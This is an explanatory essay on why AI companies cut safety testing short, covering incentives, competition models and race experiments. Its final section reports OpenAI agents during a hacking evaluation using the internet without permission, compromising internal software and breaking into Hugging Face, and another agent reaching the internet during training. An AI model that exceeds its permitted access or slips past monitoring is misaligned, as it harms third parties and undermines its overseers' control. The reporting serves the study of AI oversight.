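In large companies, schedules probably reflect priorities more than necessity. Most of the reviewed studies mention low priority, which fits this, since a company that wanted deeper bias checks could usually pay for another week of them. The e-commerce engineer's employer had decided how much safety it wanted before anyone set a schedule. Start-ups running out of money and evaluators waiting for somebody else's model can more plausibly say they lack time.

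But a deadline can reflect someone's priorities and still stop other people from testing. The practitioners who managed only surface-level checks would probably have used an extra week well, whatever their leaders thought of testing, but it's less clear that they would have been given one. If the company allows 14 weeks for the next version instead of 12, the engineers may spend ten weeks building as planned and two more adding features, which would leave no extra time for testing.

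Researchers could learn what companies do with unexpected time by studying launches delayed for reasons unrelated to testing, but nobody appears to have published such a study. A company could start the four-week testing period on the day the testers receive the final version, so that any delay in building would postpone the launch instead of shortening the test. A vice president who is happy to add two weeks to the project but refuses this rule probably expects to use the extra time for something other than testing.

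## How do rewards and managers influence the decision to test?

Technology companies commonly judge product teams by what they release and how many people use it, so a vice president who refuses to move a launch date may be doing what his company pays him to do. Most of the evidence on how this affects testing comes from interviews since 2019 with people who work on AI ethics, fairness and similar risks. Most of them worked at ordinary technology companies, and the researchers asked about the obstacles they faced but did not count skipped tests.

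### How a launch target becomes personal

Suppose the company behind the chat assistant wants two million more weekly users by the end of June, so the vice president sets a launch date of 1 June. The product manager has her annual review in July and gets a $20,000 bonus if she meets the date. The clinicians' test would take three weeks and make her miss the date.

Suppose also that one new version in five is dangerous and the test would catch nearly all of these. If released, one dangerous version in ten would cause a scandal traced back to her. Skipping the test would then damage her career in about 2 per cent of launches. If she cared only about her own money, a scandal would have to cost her roughly $1 million to make the test worthwhile. Most of the harm would fall on users, and harm to them isn't counted in her performance review.

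She also gets little credit if the test works. If the clinicians find a fault and the engineers fix it, her record shows a late launch and no scandal, the same as that of a colleague who wasted three weeks on a useless test.

Practitioners describe this problem. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), a research scientist reports that product teams respond to a proposed assessment by saying that "it doesn't align with how I'm being measured". A product manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues described the employee's side as "I want to get promoted, but I can't because I can't ship this thing." The same manager thought it disastrous for a company to block launches without telling people how to proceed.

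Earlier interviews found the same lack of credit. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) spoke to 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Eleven of them did their responsible AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and one said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. Most interviewees found it hard to show what their work had achieved, because their companies measured clicks, new users and lost customers, and no one could trace a change in these numbers to a harm that had been prevented.

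### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

The fullest account of these pressures is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former responsible AI staff at companies with about 6,000 employees or more. Four interviewees worked in machine learning but did not focus on responsible AI. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

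Their first finding is that launches displace ethics work. Product managers control the time and money for a fairness test. Interviewees found them friendly until a recommendation threatened the launch date. One former employee of a large company summarised the usual reply as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when little could change. Another interviewee said sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

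A director at a large company gave a different explanation. He had never consulted its fairness team because each product team had its own standards and the company already reviewed launches. He said ethical problems "rarely surface", though academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting his employer, but he may also have believed what he said. If so, changing his bonus would do little until someone convinced him that the existing reviews missed problems.

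Teams at many technology companies base their targets on a "North Star" metric, a single figure such as monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on keeping people engaged had to help show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it. He never saw evidence that concrete, so the company carried on. In effect, the company could launch a feature without proof that it was safe, but then required proof of harm before it would slow down.

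Some product teams also assumed that fairness work would make their models less accurate. Dave (a pseudonym), an interviewee who worked in trust and safety, often heard this worry but did not find that it came true.

Third, frequent reorganisations disrupt the work. Staff who cannot order a test have to persuade someone who can, and that takes time. In the chat-assistant example, the head of safety might spend two months persuading a product manager to set aside three weeks for the clinicians. If the company then moves him to another product, she has to start again with his successor. The intern had three bosses in three months, but an intern's experience may be unusual, and less evidence supports this finding than the one about launches.

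Ali and colleagues conclude that individuals bear the risk of objecting. Dave had started the ethics work at his previous company, and he left because he expected to become an unprotected whistleblower if a problem surfaced close to a launch. He said the people companies put in this position are often too junior to make such decisions. Several interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

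Many people refused to take part in the study, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four interviewees did not allow recording. The sample therefore probably leaves out the most frightened employees, as well as employees whose companies handle objections well and who saw no reason to discuss organisational barriers.

### What the product managers' answers show

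Smith and colleagues asked their 303 survey respondents what made it hard to use generative AI responsibly. About 77 per cent chose a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like, 46 per cent a lack of resources or tools, and 37 per cent a lack of incentives. Since 27 per cent ticked "none", at least 4 per cent must have contradicted themselves by also choosing a lack of clarity.

A manager can be unsure what responsible use means and still know who has to run the bias test, so the 77 per cent figure does not show that nobody knew whose job testing was. Only 17 per cent chose the option closest to unclear ownership, a lack of clarity about expectations or relevance to their role. The evidence for unclear ownership comes more from the interviews. One product manager assumed that colleagues had already approved an AI tool as responsible, because so many teams had to deal with a product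 before its release.

In the survey, respondents who reported a generative AI policy at work had about 14 times the odds of reporting red teaming or similar tests, compared with those who reported no helpful conditions. The paper describes this as making the tests 14 times more likely, which overstates the difference. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If four in every 100 people without a policy ran such tests, 14 times the odds would mean that about 37 in every 100 people with a policy did, or roughly nine times as many.

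Even that estimate is shaky, because only 14 per cent of respondents, about 43 people, reported this kind of testing. Some of the other 86 per cent may have had nothing to test, so they can't all be counted as having skipped a test. About half of the respondents were product managers and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing, many of them in manufacturing or retail.

Leadership commitment was associated with higher odds of every practice in the survey, from about double to more than quadruple. Clear incentives were associated with audits, bias tests and red teaming, but not reliably with protecting private data or documenting models. People may protect data without a reward because it can be quick and needs nobody's permission, while an audit takes staff and time.

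However, the same people described both their workplace and their own behaviour. Someone who cares about the subject is more likely to know that the company has a policy and to remember running a test. Smith and colleagues also suggest that a company may introduce a policy and red teaming together, as parts of one strategy. Leaders probably do make a difference, but the survey can't show how much testing would increase if a particular leader changed her mind. (Google funded the study, and a large technology company headquartered in California circulated the call for interviewees.)

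### What changed after 2019

Rakova and colleagues found in their interviews that most organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as from the press or regulators. More than half of the interviewees worked on responsible AI alone. When one of them raised algorithmic fairness, a common reaction was "Whose job is this?" In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be deployed.

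By mid-2022, ethics reviews were more formal, at least in large firms. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 specialists at six companies between June and August that year, and people from four of them described formal review teams or programmes. But when reviews are optional, the teams most worried about delay are unlikely to choose them. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had seen a stricter system, in which every product began with an impact assessment and sensitive uses went to a committee for approval.

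Job titles and procedures seem to have improved faster than rewards. Interviewees in 2019 described goals based on revenue, specialists in 2022 said that product teams worked towards launches, and product managers interviewed by Smith and colleagues still linked promotion to shipping. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the studies sampled different people and the 2022 specialists mostly worked for multinational companies that could afford a review team.

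The 2022 study also tested a possible solution. The researchers introduced interviewees to two methods from safety engineering, each in about five minutes. In one, engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and score each failure for severity, likelihood and chance of detection. In the other, they map how people and machines control one another and look for unsafe actions. Interviewees liked the structure, but a product manager said engineering teams would take part only if companies dramatically changed their incentives.

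Ethics staff in earlier work described product managers as the people who decide, which doesn't fit the "guardrail" role that product managers claimed for themselves in later work. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a product manager may be able to refuse a bias test on her own but need permission to delay a launch because of one.

### What engineers do when they object

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed software engineers about any ethical concern they had had at work. The study collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and included interviews with 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance, so the study provides evidence about objecting in general but little about safety evaluations. People with a story to tell chose to take part, so the answers can't show how common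 conflicts over such concerns are.

One interviewee once reported a possible fault in construction crane software. Several prominent crane accidents had made everyone nervous, so the company investigated thoroughly and traced the problem to a data entry error. Another time, he objected to a feature that rounded off map coordinates and would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He proposed flagging properties near a boundary for a second check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. He spoke up both times, so the different outcomes probably had more to do with what the people above him stood to lose.

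Other engineers said their finances affected their choices. Some had families to support. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B work visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and can't quickly find another. In contrast, a man who had inherited life insurance money no longer needed his salary. After another interviewee raised a concern, a director told her that her career in the aid sector was "pretty much over". Fear of punishment kept some people quiet, while a few found it harder to object to a boss they liked.

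An engineer working on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients, so he refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. In another case, the company hired someone else to do the work an employee had refused. Refusals seem to have the most effect when the employee is hard to replace or several people refuse together.

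A larger, more recent survey also suggests that many developers comply. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reported on a 2024 survey of 421 developers by the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. About 74 per cent said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", and over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The researchers warned that resisting such tasks could limit a developer's career. But respondents might have agreed because they feared for their jobs, wanted the money or thought that a security tool could justify some restrictions.

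### Four causes of the same missing test

Interviewees often describe reward, fear, unclear ownership and lack of authority as one problem, which they usually call "no support from leadership". In Dave's account, quarterly goals discouraged testing, he feared the consequences of reporting a problem, and he was too junior to stop a launch. Ownership was clear, however, because everybody would have expected him to deliver the bad news.

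An investigator who found that a company had launched the chat assistant without the clinicians' test could look for different evidence of each cause.

| Cause | What the investigator might find | A change that would test the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The product manager knew the test was her job and could have delayed the launch, but chose to meet her target. | Leave launch dates out of some managers' reviews. |
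| Fear of retaliation | Several people knew the test was missing but mentioned it only in private. | Let staff report missing tests anonymously. |
| Unclear ownership | People who answer separately name different colleagues as responsible for the test. | Name one person for each test. |
| Lack of authority | The head of safety objected in writing, and the vice president launched anyway. | Let the head of safety stop a launch. |

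A company could make each change for half of its teams, chosen at random, and compare how many planned tests the two groups finish before release. Existing records might also show whether managers skip more tests in the month before their annual reviews than in the month after. If they do, reward is a likely cause, unless launches cluster before the reviews for some other reason. Fear should have more effect on employees who depend most on their salaries, whereas confusion about who is responsible for testing should affect employees equally, regardless of wealth.

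These causes can also hide one another. If the company names the head of safety as the owner of the test but gives her no power to delay the launch, it clears up the confusion but puts her in Dave's position. If it then gives her that power but still judges her by the number of launches, she may never use it.

The evidence is strongest for reward, because people in different jobs described it independently over several years. The evidence for lack of authority is also good. An ethics analyst told Rismani and colleagues that the team assessing part of a system may have no power to act on what it finds. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held with 13 groups of people interested in responsible AI, several groups wanted the power to veto AI systems without being overruled, though people who attend such a workshop are more likely than most to want this.

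*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) draws on interviews with 40 developers, who had some power to intervene in the systems they worked on but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making. For example, an engineer who chooses which conversations to test is making a safety decision, even if she has no say over the launch.

Detailed accounts of threats and resignations suggest that employees fear retaliation, but most of these accounts concern objections to a product or feature. It is reasonable to guess that someone who fears objecting to a product will also fear reporting a skipped test. The people who told reporters about OpenAI's rushed tests stayed anonymous, perhaps for this reason. Managers can also discourage testers without threatening anyone, as the hints to red teamers in China show.

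### Why managers might test anyway, or reasonably decline

Fear can also lead companies to test. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that their leaders supported responsible AI work mainly to protect the company's reputation. Some used this concern in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Others argued that fixing a fault before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards.

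Both arguments can persuade a manager who cares only about profit, but they work best for harms that would make news. A journalist can easily demonstrate that a chatbot uses racist language. But if the chatbot gives slightly worse advice to people who write in poor English, nobody outside the company may ever notice, so the manager has little to fear from skipping that test.

Some companies have also made record-keeping harder to avoid. A product manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues described an internal tool in which teams register each dataset, its licence and how they collected it. The approval number then goes into the product's record, where security or compliance staff can check it. A manager has a personal reason to complete the record, since a gap could embarrass her later. It's less clear that companies reward such work in performance reviews. In 2019 a few interviewees had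 responsible AI in their job descriptions, but people were still hoping to see it added to product teams' performance targets.

Giving managers a target for documenting safety tests could backfire if they got credit for a test that took only an afternoon. A target for passing tests would be worse, because it would reward them for choosing easy ones. Rewarding managers for finishing the planned tests before the launch decision, whatever the results, would be safer.

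Managers also have to weigh the benefits of testing against the delay. Under the earlier assumptions, the clinicians' test stops about 18 of the 20 dangerous versions in every 100, and wrongly stops about four acceptable ones. If each test delays a launch by three weeks, testing 100 versions adds 300 weeks of delay in total, or nearly 17 weeks for each dangerous version stopped. That may be worthwhile if a dangerous version could contribute to a death, but may not be if it would only recommend bad restaurants. Delay can also do harm when the new version is safer than the current one, because people must wait three more weeks for the improvement.

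A manager who carefully considers a test and decides against it may not be doing so because of her bonus. One way to check is to look at how she treats delays unrelated to safety. If she would readily spend three weeks testing the payment system, where a fault would cost the company money, but won't give the clinicians the same time for a safety test, she probably doesn't object to the delay itself.

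## How does competition between companies affect testing?

A vice president may also refuse three weeks of testing because he expects a rival to launch first. Suppose the company behind the chat assistant plans to start testing on 11 May and launch on 1 June. In late April the vice president hears that a competitor will release a similar assistant on 20 May, so he moves his own launch to 18 May. The head of safety now has one week and cuts the plan from 400 conversations to 130. That Thursday, an engineer notices that the assistant sometimes forgets that a user mentioned an overdose. She would need three days to find out how often this happens, but she has one, so she only writes a note about it.

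The later steps in this sequence are the best documented. They appear in accounts of OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o and of practitioners who only had time for surface-level checks.

Evidence for the first step, from a rival's plans to a launch date, is mostly testimony. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI set its latest internal model to work on a famous mathematics problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. The rumours changed what OpenAI's researchers worked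 on, but the work was an experiment rather than a product launch. There appears to be no public account that follows one model through every step.

### A game with two companies

Two companies can both prefer full testing and still cut it short. Suppose they are about to release similar assistants. If one releases first, it earns $10 million and the other earns nothing. If they release on the same day, they earn $5 million each. A short test lets a company release sooner, but the faults it misses cost an expected $2 million in repairs and lost customers. The table gives one company's earnings in millions of dollars.

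| | Rival runs the full test | Rival runs a short test |
|---|---|---|
| Company runs the full test | 5 | 0 |
| Company runs a short test | 8 | 3 |

Suppose two competing companies each choose between a full safety test and a short one. If its rival runs the full test, a company earns 8 with the short test and 5 with the full one. If its rival runs the short test, the company earns 3 with the short test and nothing with the full one. Each company therefore earns more with the short test, whatever its rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both choose the short test, release on the same day and earn 3 each, though they would have earned 5 each if both had run the full test.

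If missed faults cost more than 5, the full test becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, because rushing adds only 5 to a company's sales in either case. At a cost of 6, a company that rushed would earn 4 instead of 5 against a careful rival, and would lose 1 instead of breaking even against one that also rushed.

The pressure to rush also weakens when a company loses few sales by releasing second. If customers switch easily, the first company might earn 6 and the second 4. Rushing then adds only 1 to sales, less than the expected loss of 2 from missed faults. A company may even gain by waiting. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, presents an economic model in which the advantage of moving first can make firms deploy too early, but firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experience.

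The cost of 2 covers only the company's own losses. If each short test also did 4 worth of harm to users, the total cost would be 6, but the company would still rush because it would bear only 2. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to catastrophes, where each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In the paper's illustrative calculation, three racing laboratories pass through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on research would extend it to 69 months. Those figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

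### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

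A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

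*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or, if that comes to more than 1, at complete safety. Two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 would choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
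|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams raises it in most situations. The risk falls when skill matters more in deciding the race, because teams then gain less by skimping on safety. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leading team that sees a close second cuts precautions to stay ahead.

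Later models complicate Armstrong and colleagues' result about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately published all their findings about capabilities would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn who is ahead, but Gan's laboratories can also copy the findings that put the leader there.

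These models fit a single race to a world-changing invention better than they fit a chat assistant, which has a new version every few months and a rival that can catch up. They also represent safety only as a delay. A test takes time, but a company can also learn from it that its product is fine and launch without worrying. Armstrong and colleagues' result is a good reason to expect pressure on testing, but not a way to predict whether the clinicians will lose two days or two weeks.

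### What people do in a race game

Experiments in which people play AI races are rare. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 340 finished. About 44 per cent of the participants analysed were South African and 11 per cent Polish.

Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, both chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices,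 up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

When the maximum chance of losing their points was 90 per cent, two players who always chose safe development over nine rounds would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development would reach 68, but each would have a 90 per cent chance of losing them, so they would keep about 7 on average. Participants who faced this risk still often chose unsafe development.

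Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added a third group with a maximum of 10 per cent, and it did play less safely than the other two.

In analyses the researchers had not planned, players who had just chosen safe development had nearly twice the odds of making an unsafe choice next if their opponent had just made an unsafe choice. When the analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, as the planned analyses did, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

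The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe development significantly more often in only one version of the main analysis, and only when both players had just played safely. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates pointed the other way, with those further ahead more likely to make another. The experiment also can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking, because everyone had a rival. (Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute.)

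Unlike company staff, the online volunteers decided alone, within two minutes per round, and their unsafe choices could harm only themselves. A vice president has weeks to decide, colleagues who may object and a reputation to lose. These might make him more careful, but he may also have a bonus at stake and impatient investors, which could push him the other way. The volunteers' tendency to copy a rival's last move seems the result most likely to hold in companies, because people often do the same in other repeated games, but the frequency of unsafe choices would probably differ.

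Role-playing exercises can include more realistic decisions. In one of them, Intelligence Rising, participants explore how an AI race might unfold. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws its lessons from the judgement of three senior facilitators, so it is a source of ideas about races but doesn't measure what players chose.

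### Researchers, executives and shareholders

Coxon's resignation made an existing disagreement public. A dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google described it in a New York Times article that The Irish Times reprinted in September 2026. Six of them said some staff were now urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. At a staff meeting that week, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended. A leader in the two-company game would say the same, because he would do better if both companies tested in full but worse if only his did.

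OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they had to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. The two messages sometimes came close together. In June, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself, three days after filing confidential paperwork for its offering. OpenAI announced its own filing on the day it published a similar warning.

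A planned share sale could lead a company to launch early, since investors like growth. It could also make a company more careful, because a scandal just before the sale would be very expensive. None of these accounts links a share sale to a particular shortened test.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) carried a report by Allen's Axios colleague Madison Mills on 24 November, when Anthropic's shares were already trading. More than two dozen sources talked to Mills, and they said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Multiple employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

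IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that employees also told Axios they feared leaders would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us." The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised after the company's stock market debut not to yield to pressure from business or politicians.

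The November report is good evidence of distrust inside both companies, though its unnamed sources may not be typical of the staff. It is much weaker evidence about skipped evaluations, because the argument it describes is over whether to release or train models at all. Researchers who lose that argument still have some power, because companies compete for them as well as for customers. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) carried an October report that a small group of sought-after scientists was challenging executives and shaping policy. A company that became known for skipping tests might have trouble keeping such people, so competition for staff could encourage testing.

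### Why the companies don't simply agree to slow down

In the two-company game, a binding agreement to run full tests would raise both companies' earnings from 3 to 5. But OpenAI and Anthropic feared that an agreement to pause development could bring antitrust trouble, two people told the New York Times. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit or delay what they sell, because such agreements usually harm customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that governments should create specific ways for laboratories to cooperate on safety without undermining competition policy.

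However, antitrust law doesn't explain why a company shortens its own test, because the vice president can give the clinicians three weeks without consulting a competitor.

A company might also influence its rivals without an agreement. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which a firm that convincingly commits to more caution leads its competitors to slow down too. This would fail in the two-company game, because the rival would rush anyway and take the 10. The results presumably differ because real companies can choose among many speeds, so a firm facing a slower opponent can slow down a little and still win. The commitment has to be believable, and some safety frameworks make that harder by letting a company relax its rules in response to a rival.

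Chinese competitors give American leaders another reason not to slow down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He was talking about pausing development, a much bigger step than finishing a planned test. An American company that spent three weeks testing a model with clinicians would lose its lead only if a Chinese rival were less than three weeks behind. The company's engineers could also work on the next version during the test.

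### Is competition an excuse?

Leaders who blame competition for shortened testing may be using it as an excuse for something they would have done anyway. Even a company with no rivals has a reason to shorten testing, because an earlier release brings in revenue sooner. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, said of the AI companies in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He argued that they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

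Even if he is right, a company that helped start a race can still be under pressure from it, but his argument weakens the claim that leaders have no choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), about the race to build artificial general intelligence, disputes that racing is worthwhile. It argues that racing increases catastrophic risks, that its benefits may be smaller than people suppose, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-company game, the loss from rushing may be above 5 or the prize below 10. Leaders who race would then be making a mistake, though they might sincerely believe that racing is worthwhile.

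OpenAI's testing periods reportedly shrank as competition grew, but this is weak evidence that competition was the cause, because automated testing improved over the same period and may also have shortened them. A better check would be whether the vice president gives the clinicians more time to test when a rival unexpectedly postpones a release.

Another check is whether leaders support rules that would bind them along with everyone else. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that Amodei called for binding regulation in June 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that an AI safety bill Anthropic proposed would take effect only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. That threshold would exclude most tests of an ordinary product.

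### Models held back despite rivals

Companies have sometimes held back a wide release while a competitor was close behind. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI was finishing a similar model and also planned to restrict it, according to a source cited in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over similar concerns, although Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

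So a rival's progress does not force every release. Still, these cases fit the two-company game quite well, because a developer could lose far more than 5 if its model helped criminals break into banks. The chat assistant's bad advice would probably reach the public more slowly, if at all, so the vice president has less reason to fear it.

A company can also benefit commercially from holding a model back. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos to automate much of their work, while the company blocked outsiders from using Fable, a related model, to develop advanced AI. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* points out that a company might do this for safety, for profit or to gain power, and that outsiders can't tell which. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is not clear evidence of restraint either. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions the company never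 intended to release, and its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data.

A company that keeps its best model in-house can still use it to compete with other companies. It may be most tempted to cut the tests due before internal use, because without a public launch date, outsiders can't tell when a test is late.

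## What do OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show about safety work under deadline?

In 2026 OpenAI failed to act on several warnings about its own testing. Two employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Months later, in July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. In September OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad test results.

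OpenAI ran the July evaluation but neglected the precautions around it, such as watching what the agents did and stopping them when they broke the rules. In the chat-assistant example, the equivalent would be clinicians holding all 400 conversations without anyone checking that the test version was cut off from real users. A tally of planned and completed evaluations would count the July test as completed.

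### Warnings, a breach and several pauses

Most of the dates come from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with other agents in an unintended way, and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

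On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had compromised internal software. They took it offline and made repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI connected it to its own tests. The company acknowledges that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

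By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. In late August it was still pausing some work and delaying its next model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out in early September.

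On 20 September an agent got onto the internet again, this time during training. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. Staff may have needed longer to understand this alert, or they may have had trouble stopping the run.

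OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September, three days after reporting that incident, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). All the pauses came after something had gone wrong, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it.

### What the employees told executives

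That week, The New York Times described the employees' warning in an article that DT Next republished. The two employees told top executives by email that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result. They also said staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted on them too slowly.

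Reporters saw messages containing the warning, which is good evidence that the employees sent it. The article does not make clear whether the reporters also read the executives' answer or heard about it from the employees. The employees claim that OpenAI did nothing afterwards. The article discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit is a reason for some caution, but not for dismissing the messages.

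OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said the company had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". The article quotes no denial of the exchange with the employees.

If the account is accurate, the executives wanted the tests finished because the launches depended on them, and better monitoring would have delayed both. Requiring a safety test before each launch can therefore create a new temptation to run the test carelessly. The head of safety in the chat-assistant example might get her three weeks with the clinicians and then be told there is no time to check the test version's connections.

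Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI also had trouble being taken seriously. When the security company Hacktron showed in July that it could break into OpenAI's systems, Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. A researcher at the non-profit Objective-See Foundation said that his team's report of a serious flaw made little progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. Both cases involved ordinary software security, not tests that had to be finished before a model's release, so they suggest that OpenAI handled unwelcome warnings badly even when a launch date was not the obvious reason.

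### A model with no launch date

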